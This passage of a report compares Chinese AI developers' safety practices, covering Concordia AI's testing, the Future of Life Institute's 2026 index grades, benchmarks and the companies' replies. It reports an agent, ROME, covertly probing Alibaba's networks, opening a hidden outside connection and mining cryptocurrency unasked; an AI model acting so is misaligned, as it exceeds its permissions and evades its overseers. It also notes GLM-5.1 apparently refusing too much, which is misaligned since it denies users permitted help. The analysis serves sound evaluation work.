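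Concordia AI, which is not part of a ministry, works closely with the developers whose models it tests. It has written risk frameworks with Shanghai AI Lab and Zhipu, and tested V4-Pro for DeepSeek. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, also reports on these companies and is one of the main English-language sources on Chinese safety work, including CAICT's. Concordia AI could lose future access if it judged a partner harshly, and a finding that companies ignore risk frameworks would reflect badly on its own work.

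Concordia AI's published results show little sign of favouritism so far. GPT and Claude rank above the Chinese model families, and DeepSeek did badly on the shutdown test even though it had been a client. Concordia AI could make its independence easier to judge by stating next to each result whether the developer had paid for the test or worked with Concordia AI on a framework. It could also publish enough detail for another evaluator to repeat the tests.

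Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, want China to set up a permanent centre to assess the risks of open-source AI, with members from industry, government and the safety field. They argue that China lacks an adequate way to assess open models or track how they spread. The centre could test models before developers publish the weights, which CAICT did not do for any of the 15 coding models it rated. But it would have the same ties to government and industry as the current evaluators, and would be no more accountable than CAICT unless it had to publish its results and name the companies.

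## Grades against Western developers and the companies' replies

The Future of Life Institute publishes a grade for every company it assesses, whereas CAICT withholds the names of most models it tests. In July 2026 the institute ranked Zhipu fifth, Alibaba sixth and DeepSeek eighth among nine developers. The top four were American, but Zhipu and Alibaba ranked above Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral.

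### How the institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the developers. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The panel included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zeng Yi, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

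The letter grades correspond to numbers on the US school scale, where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averages their grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. The table also gives the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December.

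| Company | Country | July 2026 | Grade | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | 2.08 |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | 1.10 |
| Zhipu | China | 0.88 | D- | 1.12 |
| Alibaba | China | 0.87 | D- | 0.98 |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | 1.02 |
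| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The Chinese companies averaged 0.74 and the American ones 1.78. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between those averages. A developer's country is therefore a fairly poor guide to its grade, except that no Chinese company is close to the top three.

Small differences between companies' scores are even less meaningful. Zhipu's score is 0.01 higher than Alibaba's. If five reviewers graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by giving Alibaba a D+ instead of a D.

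### The evidence behind the Chinese grades

The next table gives each Chinese company's December grade followed by its July grade. The last column gives the best July grade among all nine developers.

| Domain | Zhipu | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Best in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ → F | D → F | D → F | C+ |
| Current harms | D → C- | D+ → C- | D+ → D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- → D- | F → D- | F → F | B- |
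| Existential safety | F → F | F → F | F → F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | D → F | D+ → D- | D → F | B |
| Information sharing | C- → D | D+ → D | C- → D- | B+ |

For risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute looked at Zhipu's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max and DeepSeek V4. It searched the companies' documents for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, autonomous AI research, misaligned behaviour, and manipulation. It found no tests from Alibaba or DeepSeek in any of these areas. It found a GLM-5 score of 43.2% on the CyberGym hacking test from Zhipu, but did not count this as a risk assessment. Zhipu also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety tests before release.

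xAI earned a D- in this domain with little more than a few benchmark scores on biology, cyberattack and deception, so a Chinese company could probably have avoided an F at modest cost. Two of the six indicators did not separate the companies at all. None of the nine reported an independent review of its safety evaluations. Nor did any report a human uplift trial of the model in question, which would measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help.

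All three Chinese companies got their highest grade in current harms, although for DeepSeek it was a tie. This domain covers how models behave on safety benchmarks, how companies protect users, and what has gone wrong in practice. The benchmark results did not follow the overall ranking.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-Max | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
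| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Center for AI Safety dashboard (lower is better) | 56.3 | 54.5 | 60.2 | 34.8 | 42.3 | 57.7 |

Alibaba's model scored highest on HELM Safety, a set of five tests from Stanford. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored highest on AIR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses requests that break laws or company policies. A model can do well on AIR-Bench by refusing too much, and GLM-5.1 may have done so. It scored only 0.46 on XSTest, the part of HELM Safety that checks whether a model balances caution with helpfulness, while most of the other models scored at least 0.90.

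The dashboard includes hazardous virology questions that experts think a model should refuse. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered all of them, Qwen3.6-Max 99.5% and GLM-5.1 98.4%. CAISI and SaferAI likewise found that GLM-5.2 had weak biology refusals. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also answered 99.5% and GPT-5.5 answered 84%, so the weakness is not limited to Chinese models. Alibaba's dashboard average excludes a test of attacks on agents, on which DeepSeek and Zhipu did much worse than Anthropic and OpenAI.

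In early 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could access. It held more than a million records, including users' conversations. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour but never replied to Wiz. Separately, Chinese authorities named Zhipu's chatbot app for collecting more personal information than users had agreed to.

Alibaba's incident concerned loss of control. During training, an experimental agent called ROME probed the company's internal networks, opened a concealed connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall flagged the activity before its researchers noticed, and the company described the episode in a paper. Reviewers credited Alibaba with handling the problem properly and disclosing it, although the disclosure also added the incident to its public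 record.

This domain also explains most of Zhipu's lead over xAI, whose Grok chatbot had produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. Zhipu got a C- and xAI an F, a difference that accounts for at least 0.17 points of Zhipu's 0.23-point overall lead if the institute converts domain averages to letters in the same way as overall scores. xAI got higher grades than Zhipu for risk assessment and safety frameworks. Zhipu therefore ranks higher mainly because Grok did more visible harm, and its rank is weak evidence of which company prepares better for severe risks.

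None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework by June. Reviewers gave them slight credit in the safety frameworks domain for signing industry commitments, though one reviewer dismissed these as "generic". Zhipu and Alibaba got a little more credit for having dedicated safety teams. The institute describes two layers of safety work at Alibaba, one by the Qwen team on the models and another by the company's security staff.

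The existential safety grade covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Six of the nine companies failed, including Meta, and even Anthropic and OpenAI received only a D+. Under governance, the institute found no whistleblowing policy at any of the Chinese companies. Under information sharing, it found that none of them published their chatbots' standing instructions or a specification of how their models should behave.

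### Why the scores fell after December

All three Chinese companies scored lower in July than in December, and DeepSeek lost more than half its points. Zhipu lost about 20% of its score but stayed in fifth place. The lower scores do not necessarily mean that the companies became less careful.

Two reviewers left the panel between the editions and one joined. The institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Grading for risk assessment seems to have become harsher, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from B to C+ in that domain. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes, as when OpenAI dropped from C+ to C after losing 0.03 points.

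Zhipu's lower grade for risk assessment has a firmer basis. In December the Future of Life Institute praised the company for letting outside evaluators publish safety results without censorship, but Zhipu reported no outside evaluation of GLM-5 before its release, so there were no such results to publish. DeepSeek's decline is harder to explain, because it disclosed little in either period. The July reviewers may have been less lenient about missing information.

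### How silence affects a grade

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor safety work. It relies mostly on public information and assumes that companies' official statements are true. If a developer runs a thorough biological test but keeps the result private, reviewers cannot tell it apart from a developer that ran no test. DeepSeek, for example, commissioned Concordia AI to test V4-Pro, but the institute recorded no public mention of outside testing before V4's release. It is unclear when Concordia AI did the work.

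Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore missed a chance to describe unpublished work. They also lost credit directly, because answering the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Two other indicators are whether a company reports to a process run by the G7, to which China does not belong, and whether it has signed the EU's code of practice. A foreign customer may still care about both, but they are less directly related to a model's safety than a cyberattack test is.

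Reviewers cited Alibaba's retaliation against a sexual assault whistleblower, and some noted that DeepSeek and Zhipu had no such incidents on record. Alibaba still got the highest governance grade of the three, a D-, so reviewers did not treat a clean record as proof of good governance. That seems right, since a company without a reporting channel may have a clean record because nobody dared to complain.

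The institute's evidence also appears to list survey answers under the wrong company. Its section on Alibaba includes answers about emergency response, among them a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and a 24-hour duty roster, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The answers probably came from Zhipu, which did return it and which the institute commended for its incident response. If reviewers read the answers as Alibaba's, they may have given Alibaba credit for Zhipu's work. The two companies' scores were 0.01 points apart, so the error could have decided fifth place.

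Reviewers could mark DeepSeek and Zhipu down for releasing open weights, because users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards, but open weights are an advantage under the privacy indicator. The institute did not publish how individual reviewers weighed these two considerations.

The ranking does not include Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance or Tencent. The institute chose companies partly by their position on a public leaderboard in April 2026, so the three Chinese companies it graded do not give a full picture of Chinese practice.

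### What happened after the evidence closed

The July grades predate the most important steps Chinese developers took in 2026. The table shows which indicators those steps would affect and why reviewers might still give limited credit for them.

| Later event | Indicators affected | Possible reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu delays the GLM-5.3 weights (August) | Dangerous-capability evaluations; outside testing before release; risk treatment | Published scores cover only cyberattack; testing partners unnamed; paying users already had access |
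| Zhipu and Concordia AI publish a framework for open weights (November) | Risk identification; risk analysis | The framework does not commit Zhipu to anything |
| DeepSeek publishes its risk policy (December) | All four safety framework indicators; openness about extreme risks; existential safety strategy | No fixed numerical limits; no outside member with a vote on the ethics committee |

DeepSeek's policy should most affect its grade for safety frameworks, where the company got an F for having published nothing. It would affect the risk assessment grade less, because that grade is based on tests a company has carried out, not promises. To raise it, DeepSeek would first have to publish a model card with test results.

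Reviewers might also object to DeepSeek's moving tiers. They criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The panel believes such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. By the same standard, it would have to criticise DeepSeek's tiers, though the company's fixed red lines partly answer that complaint.

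The next edition may not grade DeepSeek's newly published policy, which reviewers had asked for. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten when the institute chose which companies to grade, but the institute kept it for "one additional iteration" in recognition of its research. The institute could drop DeepSeek next time unless V4, which came out after that choice, or a later model earns it a place.

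### Other ratings

SaferAI, the non-profit that tested GLM-5.2, also ranks companies by their published safety frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute based its frameworks domain on SaferAI's indicators and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. If both found a Chinese company's framework missing or weak, one finding would not independently confirm the other.

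Concordia AI's risk monitoring is a better check because it relies on model tests rather than documents. Its results agree with the index that OpenAI and Anthropic lead and that xAI has declined. The two agree less on DeepSeek, whose models had improved in three of the four risk areas by the third quarter of 2025. Both can be right, since a company can train its models to refuse more while publishing little about how it does so.

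### The companies' defence

The companies replied publicly before the July grades came out. In February 2026, The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reported that Chinese industry insiders said companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and should not be judged through a Western lens. The insiders stressed the cultural context of safety.

This argument rests mostly on Chinese law. China requires security assessments of public chatbots. It also requires companies to label AI-generated text, and regulators have acted against those that did not. Of the six Western developers in the index, the institute found a working text watermark only at Google. In December the Future of Life Institute had reported that reviewers commended several practices required by Chinese law, and that rules on labelling and incident reporting held Chinese companies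 to a stronger minimum standard in some areas.

A legal duty is also harder to abandon than a promise. Chinese companies that break the rules can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover or lose their licences, and in criminal cases their staff can go to prison. Four leading American developers weakened their own pledges to pause and were not fined.

The institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain and told them that a fair comparison was difficult. It wrote that it was not obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in America, or to follow draft laws and standards, which are common in China. Even with this summary, the reviewers could have misjudged the Chinese companies.

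The legal defence is weakest on frontier risks. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses these risks or sets out how to assess them. Local regulations in Shanghai and Shenzhen call for checks on high-risk AI, but do not apply to Zhipu in Beijing or to Alibaba and DeepSeek in Zhejiang province. A draft Shanghai standard lists malware, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous capabilities, but would require tests only for cyberattack.

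The China Media Project raises a further problem with leaving safety to the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, which sits under the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department. It considers key parts of the official view of safety "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Knowing that a model gives approved answers about Chinese history does not help a European hospital judge whether the model is safe to use.

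### Whether the Western lens is foreign

The complaint about a Western lens has some merit in the existential safety domain. According to DigiChina, a July 2026 essay in the Party's leading theory journal leaned towards a broad idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgement and power as AI spreads. Western debate focuses more on extinction or disaster caused by superintelligence. A Chinese company that worked to prevent overreliance on AI would get little credit in this domain, which is about controlling systems that surpass humans.

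Chinese organisations have largely adopted the same questions about the other severe risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the industry commitments of December 2024 use language similar to that of the Seoul commitments. Concordia AI has tested whether DeepSeek's models refuse dangerous biology requests, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. DeepSeek's policy covers nearly the same four risks as the EU's code of practice and also uses its term "systemic risk", so it would be odd for DeepSeek to object if a foreign reviewer asked for its results in those areas.

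Some Chinese scholars question the critics' motives. In East View Press' *AI for Good Major Countries Should Shoulder Their Responsibility*, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University describes "organized smear campaigns" against Chinese AI, which he attributes to American lobbying groups that want tougher sanctions and protection for American companies. Lu is not writing about the index, and his description would fit it badly, because the institute gave an American company a failing grade, ranked a French one last and had a leading Chinese researcher on its panel.

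Tu Jinhao, a former DeepSeek researcher, also criticized the industry, saying on a podcast that the race to catch up with the United States had crowded out safety work because most computing power went into training models. His remarks were reported in *Chinese AI Companies Defend Their Safety Practices Amid Western Criticism* on tech360.tv, a news site that uses AI to help write its stories, so the exact wording may not be reliable. Tu's point matches what people told Graylin at the Shanghai conference in July. It also undercuts the cultural explanation, because the problem he describes is a shortage of chips rather than a different philosophy of safety.

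### The charge of "complete passivity"

In the July index, the Future of Life Institute criticizes the Chinese companies much more sharply, arguing that leaving everything to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. The institute used the same sentence in its recommendations to Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which makes it hard to tell what each company had done to earn the charge. Zhipu had answered the survey, and the institute credited it with some safety research built into its products and with measures against risks from internal use. Seven months earlier, the institute had listed Zhipu's willingness to defer to outside authorities in an emergency as a sign of progress.

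Concordia AI's database shows that Chinese AI safety research grew from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which puts the figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries at 50 to a few hundred. Many of the Chinese papers closely resemble Western work. But the Chinese figures cover the whole country, including universities, so they do not show whether companies test their own flagship models for problems such as deception.

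The reviewers were right that obeying the law could not be an adequate plan when the law did not cover the relevant risks. Their wording is less accurate now, because no law required DeepSeek to make the release of weights conditional on a separate approval, and Zhipu publicly gave safety as its reason for waiting in August, though officials may have encouraged the delay. Both steps concern when to release a model. The reviewers had found no plan for controlling an AI system that can outperform the people supervising it, and neither step provides one.
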